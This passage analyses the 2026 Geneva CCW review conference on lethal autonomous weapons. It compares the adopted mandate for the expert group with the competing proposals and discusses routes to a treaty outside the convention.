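Løvold blames both governments for weakening the text during the week, but reports only Russian objections to the last version. Moscow had reportedly not authorised the Russian delegation to accept any negotiations. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting.

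According to 日本時事新聞, the final document requires the expert group to produce an instrument by consensus without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify which rules of the law of armed conflict apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The experts must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The table compares this mandate with the proposals.

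| Text | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven-state proposal | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

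The experts will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Their chair will report on progress when the parties meet on 10–12 November. The next review conference is due in 2031.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see it negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

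The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the fight over it suggests, because delegates will argue over a draft either way. The new task is also more ambitious than the old one, which was only to collect elements for a possible instrument. Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" is a bigger setback. States can still propose bans when the experts discuss whether the law needs developing, but nothing obliges the group to include any. Because the consensus rule also applies to the report, a single state can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.

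### What this means for the September definition

The conference endorsed the elements the experts adopted in September, so paragraph 25 is now the starting point for the new text.

The experts agreed on the definition before they knew which rules would go with it, so their agreement is fragile. If the talks move towards a non-binding restatement of the law, states have little reason to reopen a definition that covers the Phalanx and the Harpy. If the talks move towards bans, some governments will probably try to narrow it. They could use subparagraph C, which lets states exclude whole types of system, or press for a looser reading of what counts as a target that people have chosen. Supporters of a ban could reduce this pressure by saying early on which weapons they would leave in the lower tier.

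### Routes outside the convention

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution there. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution went further than the previous year's, which Stop Killer Robots complained merely encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges".

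Such resolutions don't bind anyone, but the Assembly can convene treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Negotiations there would bring in more than sixty UN members that have not joined the CCW. A group of willing states could instead negotiate on its own, which is how the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions came about after talks in the CCW disappointed supporters of the bans.

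If no state had a veto, negotiators could combine a broad definition with strict rules, but fewer states would join. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, at least at first. The treaty might still influence them, because their manufacturers would want to sell to its members and their forces have to plan operations with allies. European governments with automatic air defences would join only if they could keep those systems, so even a treaty among willing states would probably need two tiers.
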